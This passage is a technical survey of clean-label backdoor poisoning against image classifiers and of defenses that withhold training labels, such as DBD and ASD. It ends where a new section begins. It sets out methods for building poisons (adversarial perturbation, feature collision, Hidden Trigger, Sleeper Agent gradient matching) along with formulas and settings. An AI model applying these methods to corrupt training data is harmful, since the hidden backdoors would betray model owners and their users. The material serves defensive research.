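# Clean-label backdoor attacks against defenses that discard training labels

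## What is a clean-label backdoor, and which defenses discard labels?

A backdoor attack on an image classifier is a form of data poisoning. The attacker tampers with a small part of the training images so that the finished model works normally on ordinary images but outputs a class of the attacker's choosing (the target class) whenever an image contains a particular pattern (the trigger). The model's owner is unlikely to notice, because an ordinary test set contains no triggers and accuracy on it stays about the same. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the technique to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017.

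Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including birds, trucks and frogs. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the trigger is the three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern from the original attack, placed in one corner. A model with this backdoor labels a photograph of a truck correctly, but labels it a bird when the pattern is added to that corner.

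In the classic backdoor attack, the attacker stamps the pattern on some training photographs of trucks, frogs and ships and changes their labels to "bird". These photographs, called dirty-label poisons, don't look much like birds and have little in common with one another except the pattern, so the pattern is the easiest feature for the model to associate with the label.

To make a clean-label poison for the same target class, the attacker takes a photograph of a bird, alters it, adds the pattern and keeps the label "bird". The attacker still wants the model to classify a truck with the pattern as "bird" at test time, but a person who checks the training set now finds a correctly labeled bird.

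Attackers have good reason to keep the labels on poisoned images correct, because a wrong label can expose the image to anyone who inspects it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 mislabeled poisoned images among 50,000 training images, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the 50,000 by how badly each image fitted its label. The top 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images, and their wrong labels were obvious to the eye.

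Keeping the labels correct also makes the attack harder. A model can recognise a bird by its beak and wings, so it doesn't need to learn a pattern in the corner. When Turner and colleagues stamped the trigger on images of the target class without changing them further, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, only one of the ten possible target classes gave a success rate above 50%. Their label-consistent attack therefore makes the target-class images hard to classify before adding the trigger.

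NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisons than dirty-label ones, but this rule has become less reliable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, covered 20 CIFAR-10 images of the target class with a faint chequered pattern, and the trained model then assigned 95.72% of triggered test images from other classes to that class. The label-consistent attack reached a success rate of 0.57% under the same limits, but those limits were very tight for that attack, for which Turner and colleagues had needed at least 300 poisons with a faint trigger of their own.

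### What the attacker and the defender control

The defenses discussed here are for people who train their own model on data collected from strangers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced the best known of them, decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. They assume that the attacker can change the training set at will, but that the defender controls everything else about training, including the network's architecture and loss function. DBD needs no images known to be clean, though many other defenses do. For example, ASD, the method in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023), needs ten per class to start.

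Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Turner and colleagues generally assume the attacker fully knows the architecture and training procedure and has access to data of the same kind. The Checkerboard attacker designs the trigger without any data or model and needs only images of the target class to stamp it on.

Some attackers leave labels unchanged to avoid suspicion, and others because they can't change them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who puts images on the web and waits for a data-collecting program to pick them up and someone else to label them. NIST gives a similar example from security, in which attackers can submit malicious files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools assign the labels. The Poison Frogs attack makes the model misclassify one chosen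 test image, which the attacker never alters, so it is not a trigger backdoor. Clean-label poisoning is a wider category than clean-label backdoors, although some methods work for both.

### Measuring success

Two numbers describe the outcome. Let $f$ be the trained model, $x$ a test image, $y$ its true class, $t$ the target class and $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

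$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right]$$

and clean accuracy is

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \Pr\left[f(x) = y\right].$$

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the ASR is a share of the 9,000 images outside the target class. An ASR of 95% means that the model classified 8,550 of them as birds once they carried the trigger.

A defender wants both a low attack success rate (ASR) and high clean accuracy, because a defense can also stop the backdoor by ruining the model. Huang and colleagues tested a defense that adds privacy-protecting noise during training. Against one version of the label-consistent attack, it reduced the ASR from 99.33% to 7.97%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.90% to 44.28%.

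The condition $y \neq t$ is easy to overlook, but it affects the ASR. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define ASR over all test images, including those of the target class. A model with no backdoor that recognises 95% of birds, stamped or not, and never mistakes anything else for a bird has an ASR of zero by the formula above and 9.5% by theirs. Real models make mistakes, so even the stricter formula rarely gives exactly zero. Yang and colleagues measured 5.20% on a CIFAR-10 model trained without poisons, so an ASR of a few percent is weak evidence of a backdoor.

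A low ASR can understate the attack if the tester uses a faint trigger. The attacker has to keep the trigger discreet in the training set, where people may notice it, but can often use a more visible one at test time. Turner and colleagues found that wherever their faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the fully visible version succeeded almost always.

### Two poisoning rates

The amount of poison also needs two figures, its share of the training set and its share of the target class. A clean-label attacker leaves labels unchanged, so every poisoned image must already belong to the target class. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training images, with exactly 5,000 in each class. If the target class is bird, an attacker who poisons 1,250 bird images alters 2.5% of the training set and 25% of the class. Even poisoning every bird image would alter only 10% of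 the training set, a limit that a dirty-label attacker can exceed by relabeling images from other classes.

The ceiling depends on the dataset. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images split among 100 classes, so its ceiling is 1%. The table also includes two other datasets that Yang and colleagues used. IN-100 contains 100 classes from the large ImageNet dataset, and CelebA-8 contains photographs of faces in eight classes of unequal size.

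| Training set | Clean-label poisons | Share of whole set | Share of target class | Highest possible share of whole set | Setting used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10% | Yang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 0.6% | 6% | 10% | Turner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250 | 2.5% | 25% | 10% | Huang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | Yang and colleagues |
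| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 1% | Yang and colleagues |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 28% | Yang and colleagues |

In the IN-100 row, poisoning 0.4% of the data set means altering 40% of the images in the target class. The share of the data set measures how much data an attacker must control. The share of the class is a better guide to what the model learns, because it determines how many unaltered images remain to teach the model what a bird looks like. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire class, the model came to rely completely on the trigger and misclassified ordinary images of that class. Any routine test would expose this failure, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to leave some of the class unaltered.

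Papers differ in how they report the poisoning rate. Abbasi and colleagues give it as a fraction of the whole training set. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), on an attack against spiking neural networks, gives it as a fraction of the target class, and so does *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), where the class also includes artificially generated images. Gao and colleagues use both in a single sentence, with 25% of the target class for the clean-label attack and 5% of the whole training set for the five other attacks. On CIFAR-10, that is 1,250 poisoned images for the clean-label attack and 2,500 for each of the others.

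### Training with and without labels

The classifiers in this research have two parts, an encoder and a much smaller classification head. The encoder turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the image. In one network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, the list has 2,048 entries. The head, often a single layer, weighs these numbers and gives each class a probability, so images with similar feature vectors get similar predictions. A backdoor works only if the trigger changes the feature vector and the head associates that change with the target class.

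Ordinary training adjusts both parts at once to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's label. If the label is "bird" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all images, whether or not their labels are correct. But a model that has already learned what trucks look like will have a high loss on a truck labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues ranked their images by loss to find dirty-label poisons. Several defenses also sort the training images by loss, then keep the labels for only one part of the set. This literature describes the method as loss-based splitting.

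An encoder can also learn without labels through self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. SimCLR, the method that Huang and colleagues chose, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours. It then trains the encoder to give the two copies similar feature vectors, and to give copies of different photographs dissimilar ones. Even without labels, photographs of the same kind of thing tend to end up with similar feature vectors. The encoder still needs a classifier trained on at least some labels to name what a photograph shows.

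A defense that discards labels keeps the suspect images in training, along with any triggers they contain, but ignores their labels when it computes the loss. Methods differ in how long they withhold labels. DBD removes every label while the encoder learns, restores them all to train the classifier on top, and then fine-tunes the whole network with labels for only the half of the images that had the lowest loss. ASD keeps a labelled pool and an unlabelled pool from the start, and reassigns images between them after every pass through the data. Both methods finish with semi-supervised learning, in which the model learns from the labelled images and from its own guesses, or pseudo-labels, for the rest. Anti-backdoor learning, which Gao and colleagues discuss alongside these two, also picks out suspicious images by their loss, but it falls outside the group because it uses their labels to train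 the model to unlearn them.

These defenses therefore restore some or all of the labels later, and an image without a label may be given a guessed one. Removing the label clearly helps when the attacker has labelled a truck "bird", because the attacker supplied the false label. In a clean-label attack, however, a poisoned image of a bird has the label an honest annotator would have chosen, and a good model would guess the same one, so it is unclear whether removing the label helps.

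## How does training without labels block an ordinary backdoor?

In ordinary training, a network learns its features and its classes together, and Huang and colleagues trace the backdoor to this. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, trained one network with labels and another without, and plotted both networks' feature vectors in two dimensions. In the network trained with labels, the triggered images formed a separate cluster regardless of what they showed. They had only the trigger and a label in common, and training had grouped them and linked the trigger to the label. In the network trained without labels, the triggered images lay near ordinary images of their true class.

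DBD turns this difference into a training procedure with three stages. We can follow one dirty-label poison through them, a photograph of a dog with a small square added and the label "cat". Huang and colleagues used "cat" as the target class and poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. If the attacker draws these evenly from the nine other classes, about 280 dog images are labeled "cat" and about 4,720 are still labeled "dog".

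### Stage 1: the encoder learns without labels

DBD first sets aside all 50,000 labels and trains the encoder with SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR compares pairs of altered image copies, called views. Each view is a random crop that has been resized to full size, recoloured and blurred. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the encoder's feature vector for each view into another vector $z$.

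The training loss, NT-Xent (normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy), compares these vectors. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph, in a batch of $N$ photographs, it is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

$\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ leaves out the comparison of view $i$ with itself. The formula is an ordinary cross-entropy for picking out, from all the other views in the batch, the one that came from the same photograph. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512, so there are 1,023 candidates, and an encoder that gave them all equal similarity to view $i$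 would have a loss of about 6.9.

The alterations determine what the encoder learns from this task. Chen and colleagues found that with only one kind of alteration, a network could match the views almost perfectly and still learn poor features. They suspect the network relied on colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them without recognising anything in them, unless the colours are changed too. A trigger could become a similar shortcut. If the square survived in both views of the dog, it would help the encoder tell that pair from most photographs, which have no square. The defense therefore needs the cropping, recolouring and blurring to spoil the trigger often enough that learning it would help the encoder little.

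When training ends, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. Huang and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data, rather than the 1,000 they had used for their plots, because they cared more about keeping the trigger out of the encoder than about making it highly accurate. The choice of SimCLR doesn't seem to matter much. When they used MoCo-V2 or BYOL, two other self-supervised methods, the ASR of their three dirty-label attacks stayed at or below 1.30%.

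### Stage 2: the labels return

DBD now freezes the encoder and trains the final layer for ten passes on all 50,000 images with the labels they came with, including the 2,500 false ones. This brings the attacker's labels back into use, so the defense can't rely on stage 1 alone. The final layer could learn to associate the square with "cat" if the dog's feature vector still contained a clear trace of it. Without that trace, the dog's feature vector resembles those of many other dogs, and its label disagrees with theirs.

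An image like that resembles an ordinary labelling mistake, and DBD treats it as one. In place of plain cross-entropy it uses symmetric cross-entropy, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) designed for data with wrong labels in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let $p(k|x)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for image $x$, and let $q(k|x)$ be 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. The loss adds a reversed term to the usual one:

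$$\ell = -\alpha \sum_{k} q(k|x) \log p(k|x) \; - \; \beta \sum_{k} p(k|x) \log q(k|x)$$

The reversed term contains the logarithm of zero, which Wang and colleagues replace with a negative constant. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, write that constant as $-C$ and show that the reversed term then reduces to $C(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the class on the label. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, so the loss for one image is

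$$\ell = -0.1 \log p_y + C(1 - p_y)$$

If $C = 10$, for example, an ordinary cat image that the model gives a 0.9 probability of being a cat has a loss of about 1. The dog labelled "cat", which the model gives a 0.01 probability of being a cat, has a loss of about 10.4, nearly all of it from the reversed term.

The new loss also changes how hard each image pulls on the final layer. Under plain cross-entropy, the pull on the score for the labelled class is $1 - p_y$, so the images whose labels fit worst pull hardest. The dog's pull is 0.99, compared with 0.5 for an image on which the model is undecided ($p_y = 0.5$). The reversed term has a pull of $C p_y (1 - p_y)$, which almost vanishes when the model gives the label a very low probability. With DBD's weights, the total is about 0.2 for the dog and 2.55 for the undecided image. Once the layer has learned what dogs look like from 4,720 correctly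 labelled examples, the 280 mislabelled ones have little effect on it.

Wang and colleagues prove that the reversed term tolerates wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, provided that fewer than $1 - 1/K$ of the labels are wrong, or 90% when there are ten classes. A backdoor attacker's false labels all name one class, a case the proof covers under stricter conditions. A perfect classifier must be possible, and a dog must be more likely to keep its own label than to receive any particular wrong one. An attacker who relabels 280 of 5,000 dogs still meets the second condition. But the proof also assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's class, whereas in a backdoor attack the mislabelled dogs are exactly those with the trigger. The guarantee is therefore relevant only to the extent that stage 1 has removed the trigger from the features.

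### Stage 3: half the labels go again

DBD then sorts all the images by this loss. The 25,000 with the lowest loss form the trusted pool and keep their labels. The other 25,000 stay in training without labels, and the dog should be among them because its loss as a cat is high. At least 22,500 clean images also lose their labels, since there are only 2,500 poisons. Huang and colleagues accept this because they aim for a trusted pool with very few poisons rather than an exact separation. In their tests, accuracy stayed fairly high even when they trusted only 30% of the images, but they caution that trusting a very large share can let poisons back in and recreate the backdoor.

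The whole network, encoder included, now trains on both halves with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that Berthelot and colleagues published in 2019. MixMatch takes a batch of labelled images and an equal batch of unlabelled ones. The current model classifies altered copies of each unlabelled image, and MixMatch averages the predictions and sharpens them into a pseudo-label. At the temperature of 0.5 that Huang and colleagues used, sharpening means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, so a guess of 80% dog and 20% cat becomes 94% dog and 6% cat. MixMatch then blends images with one another, and their labels in the same proportions. Calling the blended batches $X'$ and $U'$, the loss is

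$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,q) \in X'} H(p_x, q) + \frac{\lambda_U}{K\,|U'|} \sum_{(u,\bar{q}) \in U'} \lVert p_u - \bar{q} \rVert_2^2$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and the label, $\bar{q}$ is the pseudo-label, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda_U$ is a weight, 15 on CIFAR-10. The squared difference limits the damage from a bad guess. With ten classes and this weight, one unlabelled image can contribute at most 3 to the sum before averaging, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

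The dog's neighbours in feature space are other dogs, so the model gives it the pseudo-label "dog". Training on the poisoned image then works against the attacker, because it teaches the network to classify a dog with a square on it as a dog.

This stage lasts 190 passes on CIFAR-10, and DBD sorts the images again after each one, so an image can regain its label if the model later gives that label a high enough probability. This helps clean images that were hard to classify at first, but it would also help a poisoned image if the model had begun to respond to the trigger. Pseudo-labels carry a similar risk. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024), which describes a later defense with the same final step, warns that a network that already has a backdoor will predict the target class for triggered images, and that training on those predictions strengthens the backdoor.

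### The results of 2022

Huang and colleagues tested DBD against three dirty-label attacks. Their version of BadNets stamps a two-by-two-pixel square on the image, Blended lays a faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image, and WaNet warps it slightly. On CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the ASR from at least 98% for each attack to 0.96% for BadNets, 1.73% for Blended and 0.39% for WaNet, and clean accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR stayed below 0.4% for all three, and Huang and colleagues report similar success against the label-consistent attack.

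They also ran versions of the defense with parts missing or replaced. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Version, on CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 / 94.92 | 98.25 / 94.14 | 98.64 / 94.29 |
| DBD, but with an encoder trained with labels | 100 / 93.66 | 99.93 / 93.47 | 98.40 / 81.91 |
| Label-free encoder, final layer trained with plain cross-entropy | 5.20 / 82.25 | 12.19 / 81.85 | 9.48 / 80.29 |
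| Label-free encoder, final layer trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 5.12 / 82.34 | 6.24 / 82.30 | 7.08 / 81.15 |
| The same, with the final layer tuned further on the trusted pool only | 4.02 / 78.94 | 3.70 / 78.78 | 5.87 / 78.51 |
| Full DBD | 0.96 / 92.41 | 1.73 / 92.18 | 0.39 / 91.20 |

When the encoder was trained on the attacker's labels, the later stages did not lower the ASR of BadNets, which stayed at 100%. Presumably, such an encoder places the triggered dog in the cluster of triggered images, where the label "cat" fits well. The dog's loss would then be low, so the sorting step would not remove its label.

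With a label-free encoder, the ASR was already low after stage 2. Some of the remaining ASR was probably ordinary error, because a model that misclassifies 18% of normal photographs will classify some of them as cats even without a backdoor. Symmetric cross-entropy halved the ASR for Blended and made a smaller difference for WaNet, but made no clear difference for the other attacks. In the full defense, two other losses designed for wrong labels worked about as well, with no ASR above 1.51%.

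Stage 3 mainly restored accuracy, from about 82% to about 92%, and also lowered the attack success rate further. Tuning only the final layer on the trusted pool reduced accuracy, so the gain depended on retraining the whole network and on using the images whose labels had been discarded.

### How the results have held up

Other groups have since tested DBD, and their results only partly match these figures. Gao and colleagues repeated the three attacks in 2023 and added IAB, which generates a different trigger for every image. In 2025, Zhao and Wressnegger used twice as much poison and trained the encoder for 1,000 passes. In their 2026 paper, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, they went back to 5% poison and averaged five runs. The table gives DBD's ASR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the network Huang and colleagues used.

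| Tested by | Year | Share poisoned | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2022 | 5% | 0.96% | 1.73% | 0.39% | not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | 2023 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 2025 | 10% | 14.65% | 99.91% | 15.27% | 83.23% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 2026 | 5% | 2.24% | 7.25% | 2.42% | 99.82% |

At 5% poisoning, the original result largely holds for the three attacks Huang and colleagues chose. IAB beat DBD in every test. Gao and colleagues blame stage 2, where training for ten passes over the whole poisoned set with its labels can implant the backdoor.

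The failure against Blended at 10% is harder to explain, since Huang and colleagues reported that DBD still worked with 20% of the training set poisoned. The two tests also differed in target class and in the length of encoder training, and nobody has isolated the cause. Sorting by the reversed term alone, which separates poisons from clean images more sharply, did not fix the problem in the 2025 test. It only reduced the ASR from 99.91% to 96.83% for Blended and from 83.23% to 53.25% for IAB.

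Results on other datasets are worse. Gao and colleagues measured an ASR of about 100% for Blended on traffic signs and on a subset of ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues had reported 0.16%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all seven attacks in the 2026 test succeeded at least 96% of the time. The number of classes may matter here. Each class in Tiny-ImageNet has 500 images, so an attacker who relabels 5% of the 100,000 training images gives the target class ten times as many poisons as correctly labeled images. On CIFAR-10, the same percentage gives it half as many poisons as correctly labeled images. In Tiny-ImageNet, correct labels still outnumber false ones among images from each poison's original class, but the final layer now learns the target class mostly from poisons. Zhao and Wressnegger offered a different explanation for the same failure in 2025, which is that ordinary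 features are hard to learn on this dataset, so the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap.

### What it costs and what survives of it

DBD is slow. According to Huang and colleagues, SimCLR takes about four times as long as standard training, stage 2 takes 60% as long, and MixMatch takes twice as long. These figures are probably per pass, because in Gao and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the ten passes of stage 2 took only 80 seconds, while stage 1 took 30,000 and stage 3 took 15,770. The total was nearly 13 hours. In the 2025 test, which trained the encoder for longer, DBD took 19.25 hours and plain training took about half an hour. In the 2026 test, DBD took 12 times as long as plain training.

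Later defenses keep parts of DBD's design, but most drop its slow, label-free first stage. ASD, Gao and colleagues' own method, keeps the split by symmetric cross-entropy and the MixMatch training, but starts from ten clean images per class and finishes in under three hours. The defense in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* trains one network to recognise poisons and a second on the images that look credible, then uses the suspicious images without their labels, much as DBD does. D-ST, a 2022 method that Zhao and Wressnegger describe, finds suspicious images by how sensitive they are to alterations and trains its encoder on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data.

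Zhao and Wressnegger's two defenses differ more from DBD. Both sort the training images, but they discard the suspicious images along with their labels and train normally on the rest. In the 2025 paper's tests, using semi-supervised learning as the last step took six times as long for similar accuracy and a slightly lower ASR. The 2026 method took about as long as plain training on CIFAR-10 and kept the ASR below 6% against all eight attacks tried there, including IAB. DBD is therefore no longer the strongest or fastest defense of its kind, but it remains the clearest test of whether withholding labels from the encoder helps.

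### The two assumptions behind it

Huang and colleagues base their defense on two claims about stage 1: strong augmentation damages the trigger too badly for the encoder to learn it, and a poisoned image therefore ends up close to images of its true class.

The claim about augmentation is most plausible for a small square trigger, which a crop can remove entirely. It is less obvious for Blended and WaNet, whose triggers cover the whole image, but DBD stopped both in the original tests. It also stopped a full-image trigger that Huang and colleagues had optimised to keep the poisoned images together. In the 2026 test, however, an attack called LF, which uses a smooth trigger with little fine detail, reached an ASR of 96.69% on CIFAR-10. Part of the reason may be that blurring removes fine detail but leaves smooth patterns mostly intact.

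The evidence for the claim about position is the low ASR after stage 2 and a two-dimensional plot of the features, which can distort distances. The rest of the procedure depends on this claim, because the dog photograph's features must lie among those of other dogs for its label to produce a high loss and for the model to predict "dog" once the label is removed. Both steps work because the attacker's label differs from the class the photograph shows.

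## How are correctly labelled poisons made?

A model that has learned what birds look like classifies a poisoned photograph of a bird correctly without using the trigger. Once it gives "bird" a probability of 0.99, the gradient of plain cross-entropy loss with respect to the "bird" logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, so further training on the photograph does little to teach the model the trigger. For a photograph of a truck labelled "bird", the gradient stays close to its maximum of 1 until the model learns to use the trigger, because nothing else in the image fits the label.

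An attacker can make up for this by poisoning more of the class, but the model's accuracy on that class then starts to fall. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had to poison about 70% of a CIFAR-10 class before a plain trigger exceeded an ASR of 90%. By then, accuracy on ordinary images of that class had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, so a defender who checked accuracy class by class would notice.

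Attackers need fewer poisons if they make the bird harder to recognise, give it the internal features of a different image, design a trigger that is easier to learn, or pick birds that already look unusual.

### Weakening the natural content

The label-consistent attack makes the bird harder to recognise before adding the trigger. The more effective version uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Turner and colleagues train a separate classifier and search for the altered image on which it does worst:

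$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In the main experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 300, measured as the Euclidean length of the change with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change spread evenly would alter each by only about 5. Every altered image that Turner and colleagues inspected still matched its label.

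The other version uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that turns short lists of numbers into images. The attacker finds the list that best reproduces the bird and the list that best reproduces an image from another class. The GAN then generates an image from a list one fifth of the way from the first to the second. This image still looks like a bird but is harder to classify.

With adversarial perturbations and a fully visible trigger, 75 poisons (1.5% of the target class) gave an attack success rate above 50% for five of the ten target classes. A plain trigger was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisons. The attack had no apparent effect on clean accuracy, which was 92% with data augmentation and 87% without it.

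The GAN version did worse, especially when the attacker allowed large changes. Turner and colleagues suspect that its images are too blurry. A blurry bird has few clear features of any class, so the model can classify it with only a weak association between the trigger and "bird". That association is too weak at test time, when the trigger is on a sharp photograph of a truck. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn to predict "bird" from the trigger in spite of them, as it must at test time for the attack to work. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. A little noise added before the trigger made the attack stronger, but heavy noise, which hides the content altogether, made it weaker.

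Standard data augmentation with random crops and flips almost disabled a trigger in a single corner. Repeating the pattern in all four corners solved this, and augmentation then raised the ASR. Turner and colleagues conjecture that augmented images are harder to classify, which makes the model rely more on the trigger. They also made the pattern fainter by adding or subtracting 16 from the pixel values instead of replacing the pixels with pure black and white. With a faint pattern, 75 poisons were too few.

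They then tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car photographs. With the trigger, the loss was about the same as on clean images, and often much lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same photographs stayed high to the end of training, so the model had learned to classify them by the trigger rather than the car.

This attack also needs images from the other classes, to train the separate classifier or the GAN. The classifier doesn't have to match the victim's closely. When Turner and colleagues made poisons with a different type of network, trained on a different collection of images with the same ten classes, the attack was less powerful but still clearly better than a plain trigger.

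### Copying the features of another image

Feature collision is a different approach, in which the poison still looks like a bird but the encoder gives it nearly the same feature vector as some other image. In Poison Frogs, Shafahi and colleagues used it to attack one test image at a time. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a truck, $c$, as a bird. Starting from a photograph of a bird, $b$, the attacker computes the poison

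$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(c)\|_2^2 + \beta \|x - b\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the truck, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the bird. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance. An honest annotator labels the result "bird". When the victim trains the final layer, that layer has to put this point in feature space on the "bird" side of its boundary, and the truck, which is at almost the same point, usually ends up there too.

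This works very well if the victim keeps a ready-made encoder frozen and trains only the final layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that separates dogs from fish, using one poison for each of 1,099 test images, and every attempt succeeded. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, yet overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They warn that perfect success isn't normal. The final layer in their test had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

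When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, a single poison failed. The earlier layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target image's features stayed where they were and the decision boundary hardly moved. To prevent this, they blended a copy of the target image, at 30% opacity, into 50 different poisons. About 60% of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog then succeeded. These networks still started from pretrained weights, which makes the attack easier than it would be if they were trained from scratch.

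The attack affects only the one image that the attacker chose in advance. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned the idea into a backdoor by copying the features of images that carry a trigger. For a truck with the trigger pasted on, $\tilde{s}$, and a photograph of a bird, $b$, the poison $z$ solves

$$\min_{z} \; \|\phi(z) - \phi(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - b\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

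The constraint keeps the change in every pixel value below $\epsilon$, which was 16 out of 255 in most tests. A poison made from one triggered truck might work only for that truck and that trigger position, so Saha and colleagues made many poisons together. At each step they drew new trucks, pasted the trigger at random positions, paired each poison with a triggered truck nearby in feature space, and moved the poison closer to that truck. The final layer learns to classify that region of feature space as "bird", and new trucks fall into the region when they carry the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training set, so nobody can find it by inspecting the training images.

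The main tests used pairs of ImageNet classes, a frozen encoder and 100 poisons added to 800 clean images of the target class. A model trained without poisons correctly classified 98.7% of triggered images from the other class, and the poisoned model only 43.7%. With two classes, every misclassified image is assigned to the target class, so the ASR was 56.3%. Ordinary dirty-label poisons with visible triggers had an ASR of 57.6% in the same test.

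The attack is weaker when the trigger has to work on many classes. In a test with 20 classes, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when the trigger had to work on images from one class, but 30.7% when it had to work on images from all the others. Saha and colleagues explain that a small set of poisons can't represent such varied images in feature space.

### The need to know the encoder

Both attacks compute their poisons for a particular encoder. A bird image whose features resemble those of a triggered truck in one encoder may not resemble them in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls feature collision reliable when the attacker has the victim's model, but treats differences between encoders as an obstacle.

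Retraining more layers weakens the poisons even when the attacker starts from the right encoder. Saha and colleagues tested this with poisons made from the features of an earlier layer. Accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when they retrained only the final layer and 64.6% when they retrained the last three, so fewer attacks succeeded with more retraining.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Hidden Trigger attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch. Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.87% in that setting, although they used only 25 poisons. *Sleeper Agent* also reports that the attack works only for hand-picked pairs of classes, which seems to conflict with the original results, where random pairs did about as well as hand-picked ones.

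Their own attack keeps the trigger hidden without relying on a fixed encoder. It matches gradients instead of features. A gradient gives the direction in which a training step changes the network's weights. The attacker alters the birds to minimise

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\| \, \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

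where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the altered birds with their correct label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on triggered trucks with the label "bird". If $\mathcal{A}$ is close to zero, training on the birds changes the network in the same direction as training on mislabelled trucks would. The attacker computes the gradients on a substitute network and retrains it several times along the way, so that it reflects how a network reacts to the poisons.

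On CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, Sleeper Agent reached an ASR of 85.27% with 500 poisons (10% of the target class) and 24.71% with 50. In this test, the substitute and the victim had the same architecture, and the trigger only had to work on one class.

### Spreading a trigger over the whole image

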